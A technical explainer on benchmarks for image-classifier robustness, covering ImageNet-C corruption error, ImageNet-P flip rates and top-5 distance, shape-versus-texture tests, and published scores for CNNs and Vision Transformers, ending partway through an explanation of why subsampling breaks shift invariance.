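# Testing image classifiers for prediction stability, recognition of sketches, and reliance on shape or texture

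## Which question each test answers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Researchers usually score a classifier by counting its correct answers on photographs that people have labelled. A classifier with a high score may still change its label when the picture shifts sideways by a single pixel. It may recognise violins in photographs but not in a pencil drawing, or label a cat with elephant skin "elephant". Since 2018 researchers have built separate test sets for these failures. People often call them all tests of "robustness", although a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

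### ImageNet and the standard score

Most of these tests derive from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard benchmark through a yearly competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version used since 2012, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). The organisers searched for class names on image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the class. Each image has exactly one label. Some classes are very narrow (120 are dog breeds), and calling a whippet a greyhound counts as an error.

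*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, the 2014 paper that introduced the VGG networks, defines two measures of performance. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which the correct class is not among its five highest-ranked guesses. Accuracy is 100% minus the error. The ImageNet competition ranked entrants by top-5 error, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning figures as 16.4% for AlexNet in 2012 and 3.57% for ResNet in 2015, against about 5% for a trained human. Robustness tests mostly use the stricter top-1 error.

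The labels also have faults. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five mistakes. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators marked every ImageNet object they could see in validation images from 625 classes. Roughly 40% of the images had several valid labels, and about 5% had none. The 40% is unsurprising, since the original workers only confirmed or rejected one suggested class, but the 5% is harder to reconcile with the earlier check. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) traces such errors into test sets derived from ImageNet, so a gap of about a point between two classifiers on a derived test may mean little.

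AlexNet, VGG and ResNet are all convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN passes small learned filters over the image, each covering a few neighbouring pixels, and stacks many such layers so that later ones respond to larger regions. Because the same filter runs at every position, shifting the input shifts the filter's responses too, a property called translation equivariance. This property of the layers does not guarantee that the final label stays the same when the image shifts.

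*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and feeds the sequence to a Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in which every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer. It starts with almost no built-in knowledge of how the patches are arranged and must learn this from data. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, but they matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images. This complicates comparisons between ViTs and CNNs, because the ViT has often been trained on far more images.

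### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The best-known robustness test measures accuracy on degraded photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images and called the result ImageNet-C. The types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
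- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on. They supply four extra types for tuning.

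The scoring assumes that the original label is still correct for the damaged image. This is doubtful at the top severity, 5, which *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out of its evaluation because the degradation often hides the object. A person would probably make some of the same errors that every classifier makes at that severity.

To score a classifier $f$, first measure its top-1 error on clean images, $E^f_{\text{clean}}$. Then measure its top-1 error $E^f_{s,c}$ for each corruption type $c$ at each severity $s$. The corruption error for one type is

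$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, so in a plain average, removing a tenth of the errors on noisy images would count for more than removing a tenth on brightened ones. The division makes the two improvements count equally. Using AlexNet is a convention, and Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any baseline would work, even an imaginary classifier that is always wrong. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses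 that always-wrong baseline and averages over 19 corruption types. It also calls the result "mCE", but its figures aren't comparable with the usual ones. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists the AlexNet error for every corruption type to six decimal places, which can be used to compute the usual version.

A classifier with few errors on clean images will tend to have few on corrupted ones as well, even if corruption hurts it badly. A second measure, the relative corruption error, therefore counts only the increase in error:

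$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 types. The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so it is unclear whether the clean error is subtracted at every severity. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes the brackets, and Hendrycks and Dietterich's numbers can be reproduced only if the clean error is subtracted at every severity.

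ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise. AlexNet's average error on the noisy images is 88.6%, so ResNet-50 gets about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% of them wrong, which is 47.0 points above its clean error. AlexNet's error rises by 45.1 points from a clean error of 43.5%. Dividing 47.0 by 45.1 gives 1.04, or 104%, which matches the published relative corruption error of 104. Over all 15 corruption types, ResNet-50's published mCE is 76.7 and its relative mCE is 105.0.

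ResNet-50 makes about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, averaged over corruption types (the first figure), but corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more than it reduces AlexNet's (the second). Multiplying out the table shows that ResNet-50's average error rises from 23.9% on clean images to about 61% on corrupted ones, an increase of 37 points, while AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to about 79%, an increase of 35. ResNet-50 does better on corrupted images because it started with a lower error rate on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed" between the two networks.

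That conclusion depends on measuring losses in percentage points. AlexNet's clean accuracy was only 56.5%, so it had fewer points to lose. As a share of clean accuracy, ResNet-50 keeps about half under corruption and AlexNet about 37%, which suggests progress. Both measures are valid, so a claim that one classifier "degrades less" than another needs to include the formula used.

Corruption scores do carry information that clean accuracy lacks. DenseNet-121, another CNN, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6%) and yet a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8). The same happens among much newer models. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large networks by freezing each one and training a simple linear classifier on its output. DINOv3, a ViT trained on images alone, reaches 88.4% top-1 accuracy on clean images and an mCE of 19.6. SigLIP 2, trained on images paired with text, is slightly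 ahead on clean images at 89.1% and far behind on corrupted ones, with an mCE of 30.0. (The procedure differs from the one behind ResNet-50's 76.7, so the distance between old and new figures is only a rough guide.)

### Corruption, perturbation and adversarial robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich separate three properties that the word "robustness" tends to run together. Take an image $x$ with correct label $y$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary images. Corruption robustness is

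$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x))=y\right)\right]$$

Corruption robustness is how often a classifier still gives the correct label when images are altered by corruptions $c$, drawn from a set $C$ as often as each occurs in the world. ImageNet-C approximates this crudely because it gives all 15 types of corruption equal weight, even though frosted glass is less common than JPEG compression.

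Perturbation robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a change too small to matter to a person, such as a slight tilt, drawn from a set $\mathcal{E}$. The comparison no longer uses the correct label $y$. It checks only whether the classifier's predictions on the original and changed images match, so a program that labelled every image "toucan" would score perfectly.

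Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(f(x+\delta)=y\right)$$

The adversarial test measures how often a classifier predicts the correct label in the worst case, rather than averaging over naturally occurring changes. An attacker tailors the change to the classifier, looking for the pixel pattern $\delta$ that does the most harm within a limit $b$ on its size. Read literally, the formula uses one $\delta$ for all images, though attackers normally craft a new one for each.

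Success at one of the three does not guarantee success at another. VGG-19 makes more errors on corrupted images than ResNet-18 does (mean corruption error 88.9 against 84.7), but its predictions change less often under small perturbations. Adversarial logit pairing, a training method meant to protect against attackers, is of unclear value in the worst case because other researchers soon found ways around it. But a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with it on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, changed its predictions 41% less often under ordinary perturbations.

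### Four further questions

The remaining tests do not involve an attacker. ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, measures perturbation robustness using short series of nearly identical frames. To test changes of style, researchers use ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 sketch-like images over all 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R, which has about 30,000 artistic and other renditions over 200 of them, according to *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026).

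Tests of style and corruption can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders. In the DINOv3 paper's comparison, DINOv2 does better than SigLIP 2 on corrupted images, with a mean corruption error (mCE) of 24.1 against 30.0 (lower is better), but worse on the style test ImageNet-R, with 81.1% accuracy against 92.2%.

The last two tests concern the cues behind a prediction. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made cue-conflict images such as the cat with elephant skin, for which neither "cat" nor "elephant" counts as a mistake. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time in ordinary images and measured the remaining accuracy. They argue that a classifier can follow one cue in a conflict merely because that cue is more salient, even if it could classify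 the image without it. If so, the two titles disagree partly because the tests answer different questions.

| Question | Test | Labels required | Number returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does recognition survive damage to the image? | ImageNet-C | The correct class, carried over from ImageNet | mCE and relative mCE |
| Does the answer stay the same under tiny changes? | ImageNet-P | None | Flip probability (how often the prediction changes) and mean flip rate (the same, relative to AlexNet) |
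| Does recognition survive a change of style? | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R | The correct class, assigned afresh because the pictures are new | Top-1 accuracy or error |
| Which cue wins when shape and texture disagree? | Cue-conflict images | Two classes per image, one for shape and one for texture | Shape bias: the share of shape answers among all answers that match either class |
| Which cue does the classifier need? | Suppression tests | The correct class | Accuracy with the cue weakened, divided by accuracy on the original images |

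## Building perturbation sequences and computing flip rates

ImageNet-P measures whether a classifier's top prediction stays the same while an image changes gradually. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it from the same 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs as ImageNet-C. They wanted to test stability because erratic predictions undermine users' trust and can disrupt methods, such as style transfer, that adjust an image step by step using a network's output.

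### How the frames are made

Each photograph yields ten sequences, one per type of perturbation, and each sequence has more than 30 frames. The types fall into the same four groups as the corruptions in ImageNet-C:

- noise: Gaussian noise and shot noise
- blur: motion blur and zoom blur
- weather: snow and brightness
- digital: translation, rotation, tilt and scale

Hendrycks and Dietterich used ten perturbation types, rather than 15, to limit the size of the dataset and the time a test takes. With 31 or more frames per sequence, the dataset still has at least 15.5 million frames, about four times as many images as ImageNet-C. They distribute the sequences on the project's page as MP4 video. MP4 compression normally loses some detail, so even the "clean" first frame is probably not identical to the original photograph.

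In eight of the ten types, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the frame before it. A translation sequence starts with the clean photograph and shifts it left by one pixel per frame. A tilt sequence rotates the picture slightly in three dimensions at each step, as if the camera were moving around the object. Scale sequences gradually change the size of the picture's contents, and brightness sequences change the lighting.

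Because each step is so small, even the last frame is easy to recognise. After 30 one-pixel steps, an image 224 pixels wide (the usual input size) has moved by about 13% of its width, and what remains in view is as clear as before. A person would give the same label to frames 1 and 31, and certainly to any two consecutive frames. The steps need to be small because the scoring doesn't use correct labels. If they were large, a changed prediction could be reasonable, because the object might have left the picture or become too dark to see.

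For the two noise types, every frame after the first is instead the clean photograph plus a small amount of fresh noise. Frames 2 and 20 are therefore equally noisy, and the order of these frames carries no information. Adding fresh Gaussian noise to the previous frame 30 times would obscure the picture, because the standard deviation of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of additions and would end up about 5.5 times as large as after one.

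### Counting flips

A flip is a change in the classifier's top prediction between two frames. Take $m$ sequences of one perturbation type $p$, each with $n$ frames, and write $\hat{y}_{i,j}$ for the label that a classifier $f$ gives to frame $j$ of sequence $i$. For the eight types whose frames build on one another, the flip probability is

$$\text{FP}^f_p = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ with } j \ge 2 \text{ and } \hat{y}_{i,j} \neq \hat{y}_{i,j-1}}{m(n-1)}$$

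The numerator counts the flips between neighbouring frames in all the sequences, and $m(n-1)$ is the number of comparisons. For the two noise types, the comparison is always with the clean first frame:

$$\text{FP}^f_p = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (i,j) \text{ with } j \ge 2 \text{ and } \hat{y}_{i,j} \neq \hat{y}_{i,1}}{m(n-1)}$$

The two formulas can give different answers for the same predictions. Suppose a sequence has five frames and the classifier labels them cat, cat, lynx, cat, cat:

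| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | cat | cat | lynx | cat | cat | |
| Differs from the previous frame? | – | no | yes | yes | no | 2 of 4 |
| Differs from frame 1? | – | no | yes | no | no | 1 of 4 |

Suppose a classifier labels five frames cat, cat, lynx, cat, cat. Comparing each frame with the one before it gives a flip probability of 50%, because the label changes in two of the four comparisons. Comparing each later frame with the first gives 25%. For the predictions cat, cat, lynx, lynx, lynx, comparing neighbours gives 25% and comparing with the first frame gives 75%. Sliding and tilting images are scored by comparing neighbours, so flickering raises the score, while a prediction that changes once and stays changed adds little to it. For noise, the score is the share of noisy copies whose label differs from the clean photograph's.

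This distinction is easy to miss in the literature. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes every frame as a corruption of the previous one and gives only the formula for neighbouring frames. Applying that formula to the noise sequences could give up to twice the correct flip probability, because two noisy frames can disagree only if at least one disagrees with the clean frame. Dividing the result by AlexNet's published noise values, which come from comparisons with the clean frame, would make the classifier look less stable than it is.

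### Flip rates and the mean flip rate

Some perturbations cause far more flips than others. AlexNet's prediction changes in 23.53% of comparisons on scale sequences and in only 4.89% on brightness sequences. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by AlexNet's figure, as they do for corruption error, and call the result the flip rate:

$$\text{FR}^f_p = \frac{\text{FP}^f_p}{\text{FP}^{\text{AlexNet}}_p}$$

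The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of the ten flip rates. Like the mean corruption error (mCE), it is written as a percentage, and lower is better.

They publish flip rates for each classifier and flip probabilities for AlexNet, so multiplying the two recovers a classifier's own flip probabilities. ResNet-50's flip rate on scale is 48, and 0.48 × 23.53% = 11.3%. In a sequence with 30 comparisons, that means three or four changes of label. The last column of this table comes from the same multiplication for all ten types:

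| Perturbation | AlexNet flip probability | ResNet-50 flip rate | ResNet-50 flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.65% | 59 | 14.0% |
| Shot noise | 30.06% | 58 | 17.4% |
| Motion blur | 9.30% | 64 | 6.0% |
| Zoom blur | 5.94% | 72 | 4.3% |
| Snow | 11.93% | 63 | 7.5% |
| Brightness | 4.89% | 62 | 3.0% |
| Translation | 11.01% | 44 | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 13.10% | 52 | 6.8% |
| Tilt | 7.05% | 57 | 4.0% |
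| Scale | 23.53% | 48 | 11.3% |

The ten flip rates add up to 579, so their mean is 57.9. The published mFR is 58.0, and the difference comes from rounding in the columns. As a second check, ResNet-18 has a flip rate of 66 on scale. Multiplying this by AlexNet's flip probability on scale gives a flip probability of 15.5%, close to the 15.6% that Hendrycks and Dietterich report.

Papers often print the mFR with a percentage sign, but an mFR of 58 does not mean that 58% of predictions flip. ResNet-50, which has that mFR, changes its prediction in about 7.9% of comparisons, averaged over the ten perturbation types, against 14.0% for AlexNet.

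The division gives all ten types equal weight, as it does for corruptions, so small absolute gains on easy perturbations lower the mFR considerably. Lowering the flip probability on brightness by one percentage point lowers the mFR by 2.0 points, while the same reduction on scale lowers it by 0.4. It is hard to judge whether equal weights are better than a plain average without knowing how often each perturbation occurs in a given application, so the ten separate flip rates are worth reporting next to the mean.

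For corruptions, a second, relative score subtracts the error on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich define no relative mFR because they found no natural way to do so. An unchanged image always gets the same label, so the flip probability without perturbation is zero and there is nothing obvious to subtract.

### The top-5 distance

Some applications show the user a classifier's five best guesses, and that list can be unstable even when the first entry never changes. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare the ranking of classes on two frames. Let $\sigma(i)$ be the new rank of the class that held rank $i$ on the earlier frame. Their distance between the two rankings is a double sum that simplifies to

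$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|\,i-\min\{\sigma(i),\,6\}\right|$$

For each of the five classes that were in the list, the formula counts how many places the class moved, ignoring any movement below sixth place. Three cases show how it behaves:

- If the first and second classes swap places, $\sigma = (2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, \ldots)$ and the distance is 2, one place for each class.
- If the fifth class drops to sixth and the sixth takes its place, $\sigma = (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, \ldots)$ and the distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the fifth class fell to rank 400.
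- If a class from far down the ranking jumps to first place and pushes the other five down by one, $\sigma = (2, 3, 4, 5, 6, \ldots, 1)$ and the distance is 5.

The flip probability counts the swap and the jump from outside the top five as one flip each, and does not count the change in fifth place. The top-5 distance gives a different value for each of the three. Reversing the whole top-5 list gives a distance of 12.

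The mean top-5 distance, or mT5D, is then calculated in the same way as for flips. $d$ is averaged over all comparisons (with the previous frame, or with the clean frame for noise), divided by AlexNet's average for that perturbation, and then averaged over the ten perturbation types. Before this division, AlexNet's averages range from 1.19 for brightness to 5.76 for shot noise, so its top five predictions move by a total of about one place per step of a brightness sequence, on average.

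ResNet-50's top prediction changes 42% less often than AlexNet's by flip rate, but its top five predictions are only about 22% steadier, with an mT5D of 78.3. The two measures can also rank networks differently. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, raised VGG-19's mT5D from 78.6 to 80.5 but lowered its mFR from 66.9 to 65.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that it made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations, but this is true only by the top-5 measure.

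### Why the scores ignore the predicted probabilities

The flip rate counts changes in the predicted class rather than measuring how far the class probabilities move, because networks differ in calibration, meaning how well their stated probabilities match how often they are right. Suppose a network with only two classes, "cat" and "lynx", gives them internal scores of 2 and 1. A softmax (the usual conversion to probabilities) turns these into 73% and 27%. A network whose scores are exactly twice as large gives 88% and 12%. If a slight shift of the image then makes the two classes equally likely, the probability of "cat" falls by 23 points in the first network and 38 in the second. A score based on probabilities would rate the second network as less stable, even though both networks rank the classes identically on both frames.

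Rankings avoid this, but they treat a switch between two nearly tied classes the same as a sudden reversal of a confident prediction. Hendrycks and Dietterich also outline a distance over all 1,000 classes in which the first rank matters $n$ times as much as the $n$th, but they did not adopt it for the benchmark.

### Harder comparisons, validation sequences and training

Neighbouring frames are so similar that a very stable classifier might have almost no flips. For such classifiers, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply code for a harder version that compares each frame with the one two frames ahead. In the five-frame example, it compares frames 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 5, which gives 2 flips in 3 comparisons instead of 2 in 4. For noise, where the spacing between frames doesn't matter, they provide sequences with stronger noise. AlexNet's published values are for the standard version, so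 computing a flip rate for the harder one requires running AlexNet on it too.

Like ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P has four extra perturbation types for tuning. They don't count towards the mFR. AlexNet's flip probabilities on them are 18.65% for speckle noise, 2.78% for Gaussian blur, 5.05% for spatter and 10.66% for shear.

The ImageNet-C rule against training on the distortion types used in the test also applies here, and Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state clearly whether they broke it. Researchers may train on other distortions and use standard data augmentation (altering training images to get more variety), such as random cropping and mirroring. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that cropping overlaps with translation, since a random crop shifts the picture.

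The exception now allows more than its wording suggests. AugMix, a training method from 2020, blends several randomly altered copies of each training image. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reuses this procedure and lists the alterations, which include rotation, translation and shear. Rotation and translation are two of the ten test perturbations, and shear is one of the four meant for tuning. Because NoisyMix also adds white noise during training, the paper reports a second mFR without the noise sequences. This second mFR is 29.7, close to the full score of 28.5, and both figures include the rotation and translation sequences.

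### What classifiers have scored

The benchmark's original figures date from 2018 and early 2019 and are now mainly of historical interest. Larger and more densely connected CNNs gave more stable predictions. ResNet-50 had an mFR of 58.0, DenseNet-161 46.9, and ResNeXt-101, a ResNet variant with many parallel branches, 43.2. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, had a slightly lower clean error than AlexNet (41.8% against 43.5%) but an mFR of 112.6, mostly because its predictions were unstable under noise.

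Accuracy on corrupted images did not reliably predict these scores. Two designs that process an image at several resolutions at once lowered the mCE from ResNet-50's 76.7 to about 73.5 but did not noticeably improve stability. Stability training penalises a network when its output for a noisy image differs from its output for the clean one. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's experiments, five epochs of it lowered a ResNet-50's mFR only from 58 to 57 and worsened its mCE.

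Later work got much larger gains by changing how a ResNet-50 is trained. On the leaderboard on Hendrycks and Dietterich's project page, blurring the signal slightly before each reduction in resolution lowers the mFR to 51.2, and AugMix lowers it to 37.4. Erichson and colleagues compared ten training methods and got 37.6 for AugMix and 28.5 for NoisyMix. Both methods include a loss term that pushes the network towards the same output for a clean image and its altered copies, which is close to what the benchmark measures and probably explains much of the gain. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6% but left the mFR at 58.6.

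In that comparison, adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by an attacker, had an mFR of 33.3, better than AugMix's. But its clean accuracy was only 63.9%, and its accuracy on corrupted images was 32.1%, below the 39.2% of an ordinary ResNet-50. A classifier with a lower flip rate can therefore be less accurate.

Much more training data also helped. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, tested networks pretrained on Instagram pictures with noisy labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. (Orhan puts the number of pictures at about a billion, while others give 3.5 billion.) The same ResNeXt-101 architecture had an mFR of 46.1 when trained on ImageNet alone and 38.8 with the Instagram pictures. Widening the network lowered the mFR further, to 32.7, 29.7 and 27.8. The mT5D barely changed across those three wider networks, at 53.7,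 53.9 and 52.9, so the extra width stabilized the top prediction more than the top-five list.

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, went further with unlabeled extra data. They trained a network on ImageNet, used it to label pictures from a collection of 300 million, and trained a larger network on both sets while randomly altering the images and switching off parts of the network. They then repeated the process, using the new network to label the pictures. For EfficientNet-L2, a large CNN, this cut the mFR from 27.2 to 14.2 and raised accuracy on the ImageNet-P frames from 80.4% to 85.2%.

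The abstract by Xie and colleagues reports an improvement in flip rate from 27.8 to 12.2, but the two figures come from releases with different frame sizes. The largest Instagram network scored 27.8 on frames 224 pixels wide, and their network scored 12.2 on frames 299 pixels wide. They give 14.2 as the directly comparable figure for their network. The release affects scores even for the same network, since EfficientNet-L2 without the extra training scored 27.2 on the smaller frames and 23.7 on the larger ones.

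All the scores in this table are for the 224-pixel release:

| Model | mFR | mT5D | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ResNet-18 | 72.8 | 87.0 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| VGG-19 | 66.9 | 78.6 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0 | 78.3 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.4 | 76.8 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ResNeXt-50 | 52.4 | 74.2 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
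| DenseNet-161 | 46.9 | 69.5 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ResNeXt-101 | 43.2 | 65.9 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 37.6 | – | Erichson and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with NoisyMix | 28.5 | – | Erichson and colleagues |
| Largest ResNeXt-101, Instagram pictures | 27.8 | 52.9 | Orhan |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 27.2 | – | Xie and colleagues |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 14.2 | – | Xie and colleagues |

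The mFR has been used less since then. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) used the mFR and mT5D to compare ViTs with BiT, a family of large CNNs. The most recent paper found that reports both measures is *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap* (2024). It uses AlexNet as the baseline for ImageNet and ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet, so its Tiny ImageNet scores are not on the scale used here. A search for papers published since January 2025 found no mFR on ImageNet-P for any model. The search may have missed some papers, but anyone who wants the mFR of a current network such as DINOv3 will probably have to compute it.

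Researchers still measure stability, but with their own perturbations and formulas. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, compares the answer for each altered image with the answer for the original. It calls the share of changed answers the instance flip rate, which works like the noise form of the flip probability. It also reports the share of images that are vulnerable, meaning that their answer changes at least once. In the cat-and-lynx example, the instance flip rate would be 25%, and the image would count as vulnerable. The share of vulnerable images can rise but not fall as researchers add alterations, so it means little without the number they tried.

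*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) examines accuracy after a perturbation and how similar a network's internal representations of the original and perturbed images are. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026), a paper on shrinking ViTs, reports that rotation changes the prediction of an unmodified ViT-Base in 4.72% of cases. Converting this to a flip rate requires AlexNet's result on the same test. Dividing it by AlexNet's 13.10% for rotation gives 36, but that is not a valid flip rate because the 13.10% is for the small rotation between neighbouring ImageNet-P frames.

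## Interpreting a stability score

Both a perfect classifier and a useless one can have a flip rate of zero. A program that labels every image "toucan" has an mFR of 0 but is right about only one ImageNet photograph in a thousand.

High accuracy guarantees some stability, but a perfectly stable classifier can still be inaccurate, since it can give every frame the same wrong label. If two frames show the same object and a classifier labels them differently, at least one label is wrong (leaving aside photographs with several valid labels). The flip probability therefore can't exceed the sum of the error rates on the two frames, so a classifier that is wrong on 2% of frames flips in at most 4% of comparisons.

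### Flips that lose a correct answer

A pair of frames can turn out in five ways, and the flip probability lumps three of them together. The table gives invented figures for two classifiers, A and B, and for the toucan program:

| Labels on the two frames | A | B | Always "toucan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 70% | 74% | 0.1% |
| Right, then wrong | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Wrong, then right | 5% | 1% | 0% |
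| Wrong, then the same wrong label | 15% | 11% | 99.9% |
| Wrong, then a different wrong label | 5% | 13% | 0% |
| **Accuracy on the first frame** | 75% | 75% | 0.1% |
| **Flip probability** | 15% | 15% | 0% |
| **Accuracy on the second frame when the first is right** | 93.3% | 98.7% | 100% |

Classifiers A and B have the same accuracy and the same flip probability, but A loses a correct answer five times as often. Most of B's flips are between two wrong labels. The difference doesn't show up in accuracy because A gains correct answers as often as it loses them.

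The last row is a measure that Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, use instead of the flip probability. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a small change $d$, it is

$$R_d(f) = \mathbb{P}\left(f(d(x)) = y \mid f(x) = y\right)$$

This measure leaves out every image that the classifier got wrong at first, so it separates A from B. The toucan program still scores 100%, because it is right only on pictures of toucans and stays right on all of them. The measure also scores each classifier on a different set of images. A more accurate classifier gets more of the difficult photographs right at first, and its predictions on those probably change most easily. So this number, like the flip probability, needs to be reported with the accuracy.

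Erichson and colleagues similarly define robustness as a classifier keeping the same predicted label when an input it classifies correctly is changed slightly. But the stability term in their NoisyMix training loss does not use the true labels, so it rewards agreement between two wrong answers as much as between two right ones. The instance flip rate in *Same Answer, Different Representations* also ignores correctness, so a model that answers "yes" to every question gets a flip rate of zero, the best possible score.

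### When stability and corruption robustness disagree

Hendrycks and Dietterich publish separate flip rates, which help explain why VGG-19 scores better than ResNet-18 on stability but worse on corrupted images. The last two rows below are averages of those flip rates.

| | VGG-19 | VGG-19 with batch normalisation | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 27.6% | 25.8% | 30.2% |
| mCE | 88.9 | 81.6 | 84.7 |
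| mFR | 66.9 | 65.1 | 72.8 |
| mT5D | 78.6 | 80.5 | 87.0 |
| Flip rate, four geometric types | 51.0 | 52.0 | 67.0 |
| Flip rate, other six types | 77.3 | 72.7 | 76.7 |

VGG-19's whole advantage in stability over ResNet-18 comes from translation, rotation, tilt and scale. The two networks are about level on noise, blur, snow and brightness. ImageNet-C contains none of the first four changes, so the mCE can't reflect VGG-19's advantage. A third of the gap in mCE comes from pixelation alone, where VGG-19 makes slightly more errors than AlexNet (a corruption error of 102, against 80 for ResNet-18). The two scores disagree here mainly because they are based on different changes to the image, and less because one counts errors and the other counts flips.

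Batch normalisation improves VGG-19's mCE by 7.3 points but its mFR by only 1.8, because it lowers some flip rates and raises others. The two noise flip rates fall from 75 to 67 and from 76 to 66, while the translation flip rate rises from 41 to 45. Batch normalisation would therefore help an application with noisy images and a fixed camera, but might hurt one with a drifting camera.

The figure of 65.1 may be unreliable, because the ten published flip rates for this network average 64.4. Rounding can explain a gap of at most 0.5, so one entry is probably a misprint. It may well be the entry for tilt, the only geometric perturbation whose flip rate appears to improve, even though its top-5 distance gets worse.

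### Why a one-pixel shift can change the label

Convolutional layers are translation-equivariant, so if a network consisted only of these layers followed by an average over all positions, shifting the image would not change that average, apart from effects at the image's edges. CNNs lose this property when they reduce resolution by subsampling, which keeps only every second value in each direction. They do this several times to reduce computation.

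Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example in one dimension. Take a row of eight values, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, and apply max-pooling, a common layer that takes the largest value in each neighbouring pair:

1. The pairs are (0,0), (1,1), (0,0) and (1,1), so the output is 0 1 0 1, with an average of 0.5.
2. Shift the row by one place, wrapping the end round, to get 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. The pairs are now (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,0), so the output is 1 1 1 1, with an average of 1.

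The input contains the same pattern both times, but the next layer receives very different numbers. Max-pooling consists of two operations. The first takes the maximum at every position, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, and its output shifts with the input. The second keeps every other value, so shifting the input by one place changes which half it keeps.

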